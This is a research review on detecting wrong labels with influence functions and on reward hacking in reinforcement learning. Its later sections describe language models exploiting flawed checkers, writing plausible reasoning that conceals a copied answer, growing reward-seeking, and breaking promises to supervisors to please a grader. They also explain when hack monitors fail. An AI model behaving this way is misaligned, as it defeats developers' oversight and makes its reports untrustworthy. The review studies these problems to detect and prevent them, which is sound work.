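In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on data like the chatbot company's. They trained a reward model based on the language model Llama-3-8B. The training data were 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a public collection in which people chose the more helpful of two answers.

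To add a length bias, they took a random 20% of the comparisons and made the longer answer the winner, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy, they had two language models rate how much each answer flattered or agreed with the user. They then reversed 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic answer, choosing pairs with fairly similar ratings.

Each reference set opposed one bias. The "Concise" set contained 2,629 held-out comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, and the "Less Sycophantic" set contained 171 in which the less sycophantic answer had won. Min and colleagues approximated the curvature with an existing method called DataInf, which needs only dot products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000, which made the calculation 2.5 times as fast and barely changed the results.

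| Score | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the reference set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest reference examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance scores also use the reference set, but compare the model's internal activations instead of its gradients. Access to trusted examples therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage of influence. Influence also caught more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false alarm rate, although both models are now several generations old.

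Even with an AUC of 0.8, a reviewer would have to check many unaltered labels. When the method caught 80% of the labels reversed for length, it also flagged about 34% of the unaltered ones, so only about 14% of its flags would be on reversed labels. For sycophancy, it flagged 51% of the unaltered labels, and only about 6% of its flags would be on reversed ones.

These figures understate the method's value because some unaltered labels were already wrong. Min and colleagues therefore ran it on the original data and had four people, including two of the paper's authors, judge the 100 most suspect comparisons without seeing the labels. They used 100 random comparisons as a baseline.

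| Comparisons | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence in the paper, since nobody introduced these errors deliberately. It is also a reason not to reverse labels automatically, because more than a third of the most suspect labels were correct.

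A company that already suspects a length bias could count words and flag every label that favours the longer answer, which would catch all the reversed labels. Based on how often the longer answer originally won, this rule would have an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70. Influence does better, but its lead over this rule is smaller than its lead over the other scores.

### Retraining on the corrected labels

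Min and colleagues also reversed the most suspect labels and retrained the reward model. The table shows how often the retrained models agreed with held-out labels, first on the reference set and then on the opposite kind of comparison, where the longer or more sycophantic answer was preferred. The last column is the average of the two, weighted by set size.

| Training labels | Reference set | Opposite set | Both |
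|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias added | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Most suspect 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
| Sycophancy bias added | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Most suspect 6.26% reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

The gains on the reference sets are partly circular, because the researchers chose which labels to reverse by their effect on those same comparisons. In the length experiment, reversing labels made the model favour shorter answers, but its overall accuracy was just below the 50% expected from guessing, both before and after the change. The sycophancy result is more encouraging, because overall accuracy rose by about six points.

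### What the reference set has to contain

The choice of reference set determines which labels look wrong. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with comparisons that the longer answer had won, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.202, close to the 0.20 that reversing every score would give. In the toy example, reversing the trusted direction also reverses every score.

The reference set can be small. Performance levelled off at about 50 examples for length and 100 for sycophancy. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear benefit from increasing their reference set from 10 to 1,000 examples per class. They suggest that correct examples of a class have gradients in almost the same direction, so a few are enough to estimate that direction.

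Similarity to the training data matters more. With 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, another public collection, the AUC for length was only 0.620, about the same as for the reward model's own confidence. The shorter answer also won in all of these comparisons, but the prompts came from a wider range of real conversations and a newer model wrote the answers. A company probably can't expect a ready-made reference set to work well on its own data.

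The Concise set also contained human error, since its labels came from the same collection as the training data. Min and colleagues selected comparisons whose outcome could not be explained by a preference for length. In the toy example, keeping only the judgements that favoured the shorter answer would leave exactly the correctly labelled conflict cases, even with b = 0.8. This method requires the developer to name the bias, and it fails if annotators follow the bias every time. It also keeps any labels with the opposite error, such as those caused by a careless preference for short answers.

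A developer who can't name the bias could start from the model's mistakes. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, scored each training label by its average influence on the test images that the model misclassified. They trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines after relabelling a random 20% of the nines as fours. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the others. On chest X-rays, where they had changed 20% of the positive labels for one disease to negative, the changed labels also tended to score higher, but the separation was much weaker.

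In the toy example with b = 0.8, the trained model would be wrong on exactly the conflict cases in a random trusted sample, so checking it against the trusted labels would identify them even if no one had suspected length. The sample would have to be large enough to include some conflict cases, and its labels would have to be correct.

None of these experiments covers the hardest case, in which most labels are biased. Min and colleagues applied the length rule to a random fifth of the comparisons, which left about four in five of the labels favouring a shorter answer unchanged. Ignoring any bias in the original labels, b was about 0.2, and comparing the toy labels with one another also works at that level. The calculation with trusted conflict cases suggests that a reference set should still work when b is 0.8, but an experiment that reversed most of the labels favouring shorter answers would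 test this much better.

### Correcting a labeller's strategy

Trusted labels can also help a person label better. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert, Alice, has time to label only 432 comparisons, while a non-expert, Bob, labels 8,218. Both see the same ratings of each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and prefer the answer with the higher weighted total. Alice gives verbosity a negative weight, but Bob gives it a positive one and, in most of the versions tested, also gives complexity too much weight.

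The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Calculate each label's influence on the loss for Alice's comparisons.
3. Split Bob's labels at the median into a more harmful and a less harmful half.
4. Find the weights on the four ratings that best separate the two halves, and give them to Bob as a new strategy.

Bob initially agreed with Alice on about 73% of comparisons. The new weights raised this agreement by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%, averaged over five versions of Bob. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough. The two distance scores made Bob worse.

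Alice's set was an ordinary sample of comparisons, so nobody had to name Bob's bias. Bob's habits affected more than a quarter of the labels, so even a small sample contained many disagreements. But the simulation assumes that Alice and Bob rate every answer identically and differ only in what they value. A real non-expert may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong, and new weights would not fix that.

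### How reliable influence estimates are

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which rarely happens in large networks. Training twice on the same data can also give different models, so removing a label has no single effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proposes predicting how the distribution of possible outcomes depends on the data. It shows that influence functions follow from this approach without the usual assumptions about the shape of the loss. Influence scores can therefore be meaningful even when the textbook conditions don't hold, but only experiments can show how good they are.

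Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly perform poorly. In one test, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then looked for the training example with the most influence on a harmful answer. With 20 harmless examples, three gradient-based methods picked a harmful example at least 92% of the time. With 230, they did so at most 7% of the time. Picking the training example with the most similar internal representation succeeded about 98% of the time in both cases.

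They give three reasons. First, damping can overwhelm the estimated curvature, which reduces the formula to a plain dot product of gradients. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmful data did, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size.

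Representations help find harmful examples, but they probably don't work as well for finding wrong labels. Harmful examples differ in content from harmless ones, whereas a wrong comparison can contain the same two answers as a right one. In the reward-model experiment by Min and colleagues, scores based on distances between representations did little better than chance.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled evaluation in *Under the Influence*, with mixed results. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked what share of the ten most influential training sentences were among those removed. At best, 86% were for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and at most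 35% for facts. Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

The results depended on how each method handled curvature. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was the weakest. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) reports a similar result for a one-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Gradient similarity found harmful comparisons about as well as random choice did, though it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones.

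Removing the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful influence raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The reference set was 100 random held-out comparisons, not chosen to oppose a known bias. The model's input also excluded the original texts, so it could not detect inaccurate summaries.

Better estimates are possible with more computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the entire training run to calculate how a model's output would respond to changes in the weight of each training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the method's predictions of the effect of removing training data as nearly perfect. The method needs a forward and backward pass through training for each test example, but the average loss on a reference set is a single number, so one such pass should be enough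 to score every label against it. Even accurate estimates would still reflect any bias in the reference labels.

### Learning when a weak teacher is right

Trusted labels can instead train a separate error detector. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) applies this idea to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker teacher's labels. A *trust function* is a small network that estimates the probability that the teacher's answer is correct, using the teacher's last-layer internal state at the end of the answer. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

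The trust function learns from ground truth, meaning examples for which the researchers know whether the teacher's answer was correct:

| Task | Ground truth for training | Where they applied it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | MMLU, a broad knowledge test | five other question sets | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | MATH, competition problems | Omni-MATH, harder problems | 0.83 |
| Chess puzzles | puzzles from the site Lichess | other Lichess puzzles | 0.91 |

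These figures are for small teachers from the Qwen3 family. On multiple-choice questions, training on the selected answers was statistically as good as training on the same number of true labels in five of eight cases, and better in one. In mathematics, students gained 89% to 93% as much from the selected answers as from true labels, even though about 30% of the selected answers were wrong.

A trust function can in principle catch systematic errors, because it uses correct labels to learn where the teacher tends to fail. A regular mistake might be easier to learn than a random one. But the function needs far more trusted labels than the 50 or so that influence functions used. On chess puzzles, its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The function also transferred poorly between tasks with different formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to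 chess.

The chatbot company would have a harder time finding ground truth, since there is no answer key for which of two answers is better. In the multiple-choice results, the AUC was almost perfect on some science questions but only 0.69 to 0.76 on questions about social situations, which are probably closer to judging chatbot answers.

Even chess has imperfect ground truth. Lichess lists one best move per puzzle, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the trust function had kept some other moves that a chess engine rated at least as good. Replacing the teacher's moves with the listed ones made the students slightly worse.

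Uzunoğlu and colleagues also examined whether the selected examples had more coherent gradients. They did this only for chess and used gradients with respect to the student's last-layer activations, not its parameters. For each selection method, they found the few directions that best captured all the gradients and measured how much of each gradient lay along them. Gradients from examples that the trust function selected lay more along these shared directions than gradients from examples chosen at random or by the teacher's confidence.

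This connects reliable labels with gradient agreement, but it does not show that agreement can identify reliable labels. The researchers first used ground truth to help select examples, then measured coherence. The trust function also favoured easier puzzles, and easy examples can have more coherent gradients whether or not their labels are more accurate, as Chatterjee and Zielinski found with ImageNet. Keeping only the comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred could also make the gradients more coherent.

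## Faulty rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the share of wrongly rewarded examples can grow during training, whereas the share of wrong labels in a fixed dataset stays the same. The model writes its own responses, a checker or reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, training also makes responses that exploit it more likely, so they can appear more often among later training examples.

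*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the intended task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with built-in loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to.

### How a flaw spreads

Suppose the test suite for a programming problem has no test with an empty input. A model writes a correct program 20% of the time, a program that passes the tests but crashes on an empty input 30% of the time, and a program that fails the tests 50% of the time. Each program has its own parameter, and a program that passes earns a reward of 1.

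One training step of size 1 changes the three probabilities to 23.0%, 36.3% and 40.6%. Both passing programs gain, but the flawed one gains more. Both earn the same reward, but the model writes the flawed one more often, so training reinforces it more often. If the correct program had been more common, it would have gained more instead.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for language models. Apart from noise, a response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times a term for how highly it and related responses are rewarded. Biologists use equations of this form to describe how successful variants spread through a population.

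Training can make a trait more common even if the reward ignores it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation with GRPO, a common training method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on a response's quality, but a trait correlated with quality became more common, and one negatively correlated with it became rarer. A trait that no response showed could not spread. If better answers tend to be longer, the chatbot company's answers could therefore get longer even under a reward that ignores length.

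### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a flawed checker makes a model worse. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is then

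correctness = p(1 − q)

If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 50%, correctness falls from 48% to 40%. At any moment, correctness is falling if

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks. The right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more responses overall.

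Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. They started acceptance at two thirds and varied the hacked share. The middle columns give the two sides of the inequality at the start of training, calculated from their settings.

| Hacked share at start | p × growth of q | (1 − q) × growth of p | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
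| 10% | −0.008 | 0.048 | rises |
| 30% | 0.006 | 0.035 | rises, then falls |
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.031 | falls |

Acceptance rose in all three cases, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. In the middle case, even checking true correctness early in training would have reassured the developer.

### Why rejected responses matter

Whether the hacked share grows depends on the gradients of all three groups of responses, including the rejected ones. Write u_c, u_h and u_r for the average directions in which the parameters must move to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. Moya and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct responses grows at the rate

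p(1 − p) × [(u_h − u_c) · (u_c − u_r) + q‖u_h − u_c‖²]

They call the second term in the brackets *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it increases with q because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The first term, *leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive if the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses.

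In the simulation, one feature distinguishes hacks, where it averages +1, from correct responses, where it averages −1. The feature might represent how closely a program is tailored to the known tests. Moya and colleagues kept the hacked share at 30% and changed only the feature's average among rejected responses.

| Average for rejected responses | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
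|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.2 | +1 | 2.2 | rises briefly, then falls |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | rises, then falls |
| +0.5 | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | rises |

Training moves the model towards what accepted responses have in common and away from what rejected ones share. With a hacked share of 30%, the feature averages −0.4 among accepted responses. If it averages +0.5 among rejected ones, training lowers it, which favours correct responses. If it averages −1.5 among rejected ones, training raises it, which favours hacks.

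In this simulation, the hacked share grows at first if it is above (1 + μ)/2, where μ is the feature's average among rejected responses. If μ is 0, this threshold is 50%, the same as for biased labels in the quality-and-length example. If μ is −0.5, the threshold is 25%, so hacks can take over even when only a minority of rewards are wrong.

The formula also implies that the hacked share grows exactly when the gradients of hacks agree more, on average, with the overall reward gradient than the gradients of correct responses do. While that share is growing, a detector that treats low agreement as a sign that a response was wrongly accepted would therefore rate correct responses as more suspicious, on average, than hacks.

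### What the training record leaves open

A more elaborate detector would have the same problem. Moya and colleagues consider a monitor with access to everything training produces, including all prompts, responses, rewards, parameters and gradients, but no other information about correctness. Suppose some of the accepted responses are correct under one rule and the rest are hacks, while a second rule swaps the two groups. The training record is the same under both rules, as it was for the two companies with identical labels, so however the monitor classifies an accepted response, it is wrong under one of the rules.

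This ambiguity also limits attempts to reduce hacking without identifying individual hacks. Any update that makes hacks less likely under one rule makes correct responses less likely under the other. So no method that relies only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses.

The same limit applies to the common precaution of penalizing the model for moving far from a reference model. Researchers usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each response. If the divergence is 0.02, the probability of a hack can differ from the reference model's by at most 10 percentage points. It can be higher or lower, so the penalty limits the damage without favouring correct responses.

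The result shows that no method is guaranteed to work for every possible rule. A method can still work on a particular task, and knowing what the task requires can rule out one of the two rules. For example, someone who knows that a program must handle empty inputs can reject programs that pass the tests but fail on those inputs.

### Using audits to change the update

An *audit* determines whether an accepted response is correct or a hack. Moya and colleagues calculate the gradient of the probability of the hacks found by audits, and at each training step they also move the parameters in the opposite direction. This can make correct responses less likely too, because the same parameters affect both. In a simulation with a small neural network, it initially made both hacks and correct responses less likely.

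They therefore remove the part of the push that lies along the reward gradient. The remaining push does not change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment, so any probability it removes from hacks goes to correct responses. It still has to be strong enough to overcome the reward's pull towards hacks.

They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The checker graded only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses.

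After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were audited. The researchers had already taught the model the hack, so the experiment tests whether training spreads an existing hack. It also assumes perfect audits, and an auditor who missed the same errors as the checker would provide no useful correction.

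### Gradient Fingerprint

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents Gradient Fingerprint, a method that needs far less inspection. It looks for hacks that are hard to spot in a *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes as it works towards its answer. For example, a model may copy an answer hidden in the prompt and then write a plausible derivation that never mentions the copying.

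The method has six steps:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, by comparing each layer's output with that of the layer before.
2. Add adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, to those layers. Calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to write the trace, using only the adapters' parameters.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the trace's fingerprint.
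4. Divide all the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
5. Have a judge read the 16 traces closest to each centre and mark each one as hacking, not hacking or unclear. The cluster with more "not hacking" verdicts becomes the non-hacking cluster.
6. Score every trace by its distance from the two centres.

If d₊ is the squared distance from the non-hacking centre and d₋ the squared distance from the hacking centre, the score is

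e^(−d₋) / (e^(−d₊) + e^(−d₋))

A trace with d₊ = 0.9 and d₋ = 0.4 scores 0.62, so it probably belongs with the hacks.

The gradient in step 2 does not depend on the reward, which is useful because a hack and an honest solution get the same reward. With GRPO, the reward gradient is zero when every response to a prompt passes, since they all get the average score.

The first four steps divide the traces into two groups, but identifying which group is hacking depends entirely on the judge, which reads 32 traces. In the experiments, the judge was the language model GPT-5.3, which was not told what the loophole was. If it had judged the hacks more convincing than the honest solutions, it would have swapped the clusters' labels, and nothing in the gradients would have revealed the mistake.

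### Detection on three tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming and logic. The mathematics prompts contained the correct answers disguised as problem numbers, and the programming tasks had a similar loophole. The logic questions were multiple choice, so a model could earn the reward by guessing correctly after faulty reasoning.

To determine which mathematics and programming responses were hacking, they replaced the hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as non-hacking if it was still correct, and as hacking if it was correct only with the right hint. For the logic questions, another language model, GPT-5, judged whether the reasoning was sound. That evidence is weaker, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 might make similar mistakes.

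They compared the method with two others. A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a language model that reads each trace and decides whether it is a hack. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points and tests whether the model can already give the rewarded answer, which suggests that it did not need the rest. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

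For comparison, the label-swap audit's precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.72 on memorized image labels correspond to an F1 of 0.83.

| Task | Gradient Fingerprint | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Mathematics, early in training | 76–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

F1 depends on how common hacking is, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores. The comparison with the monitor favours Gradient Fingerprint, because the monitor used models older and smaller than GPT-5.3. Wang and colleagues present the monitor as a typical text-based method, not the best possible one.

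Clustering gradients worked better than clustering the model's internal representations from the same layers. On mathematics after five training steps, Wang and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.77 with gradients and 0.65 with representations. Much of the performance therefore comes from the clustering and inspection used in both cases. Trace length and gradient norm did not clearly separate hacks from other responses. On mathematics after five steps, the average gradient norm was 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for other responses.

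### When hacks take over

The method works worst when hacking is most common. On mathematics, F1 fell from 0.76 after ten steps to 0.67 after 15 and 0.16 after 20, by which point 92% of the cases were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits a large group of hacks in two instead of separating them from the few honest solutions. Wang and colleagues argue that early detection matters more because a developer can still intervene. But a developer who starts checking late could get a confident answer that is mostly wrong.

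After ten steps, 82% of the responses in the cluster the judge had labelled non-hacking passed the hint-swap test, compared with 34% in the other cluster. After 20 steps, only 47% of the responses in the non-hacking cluster passed, so most of them were hacks. The pass rate in the other cluster had fallen to 4.5%, so the judge still had the two labels the right way round.

The judge was too generous on programming. It marked between 94% and 100% of the traces it read from the better cluster as non-hacking, but only 55% to 59% of that cluster passed the hint-swap test. The method can tolerate such mistakes because it needs the judge only to pick the better of the two clusters, but a developer should not assume that the better cluster is free of hacking.

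Two clusters can also be too few. On the logic questions, a third group of traces appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 83% to 77%. Running K-means with more clusters does not always help. On mathematics after ten steps, F1 was 75% with two clusters and 63% with four.

### Training on the filtered responses

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to repair a model. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacks dominated, sampled new responses and kept those with correct final answers. They then removed suspected hacks and trained the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which for mathematics and programming counts only responses that pass the hint-swap test.

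| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole, to the end | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Stopped early, then trained on randomly chosen responses | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Stopped early, then trained on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
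| Stopped early, then trained on responses chosen by Gradient Fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

On mathematics, most of the improvement over full training came from stopping early, which any detector that caught the problem in time would allow. With Gradient Fingerprint, the model answered about nine more of 440 test questions correctly in mathematics than with TRACE, and about seven more of 230 in logic, so these differences could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger in programming, where the model solved about 21 more of the 271 problems with Gradient Fingerprint than with TRACE, and where training on responses chosen by TRACE or at random produced a worse model than stopping early.

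### Whether varied tasks protect against bad rewards

Each of these experiments involves only one kind of loophole. A developer might hope that training on many different tasks would filter loopholes out. Exploiting a gap in one test suite increases reward only where that suite is in use, while careful reasoning increases it everywhere. The gradients for careful reasoning would then add up across tasks, like those for the shared feature in the six-feature model, and few tasks would reinforce any one loophole.

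This fails if the tasks share a flaw. A reward model with a length bias may favour longer answers whether the question is about cooking, law or history. Varied tasks can also favour *reward-seeking*, a more general strategy of working out what the grader (the process that scores the responses) rewards and doing that. This strategy can score well on every task, even if each grader has a different flaw.

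*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start of training, the more diversity it takes for reward-seeking to dominate, but enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each training step on a task multiplies by 1.01 the odds of any strategy that earns reward on that task. At the start, the odds of exploiting a task's loophole are 0.1, and the odds of reward-seeking are 0.001. The developer can run at most 1,000 steps.

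| Training | Odds of exploiting a particular loophole | Odds of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps on one task | about 2,100 | about 21 |
| 100 steps on each of ten tasks | about 0.27 | about 21 |

With one task, the loophole stays 100 times as likely as reward-seeking. With ten tasks, each loophole gets only a tenth of the training, while all of the training reinforces reward-seeking. The calculation assumes that learning to track the grader on one task carries over fully to the others. If it doesn't, reward-seeking loses its advantage.

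Varied training reinforces both reward-seeking and doing what the developer intended, because both earn reward on every task. They earn different rewards only where the grader's judgement differs from the developer's intention, and there reward-seeking earns more. Varied tasks can therefore weaken loopholes that work only on some tasks without protecting against reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

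### Measurements of reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what the model believes its grader and developers want. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implies that the grader wants one thing and the developers another, and the other set reverses the two. The more the copies' behaviour diverges, each towards what it believes its grader wants, the more reward-seeking the model is.

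They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader said to reward completing the task | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
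| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also favored the grader more strongly during training, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to the documents in general.

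In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, not gradients, and did not compare training on more and less varied tasks. They expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking because models that track the grader score well in many environments. They also warn that adding more kinds of training tasks may not remove this behaviour, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that follows its developers' intentions.

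Gradients from different tasks may share a reward-seeking direction, though this is a further inference. A shared direction would explain the trend in o3, and it fits OpenAI's report that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation, across diverse environments, as such training progressed. A direct test would take traces from unrelated tasks in which the model reasons about its grader, and compare their gradients. Even if the gradients agreed, someone would still have to read the traces to find out what they had in common.

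The behavioural trend may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.
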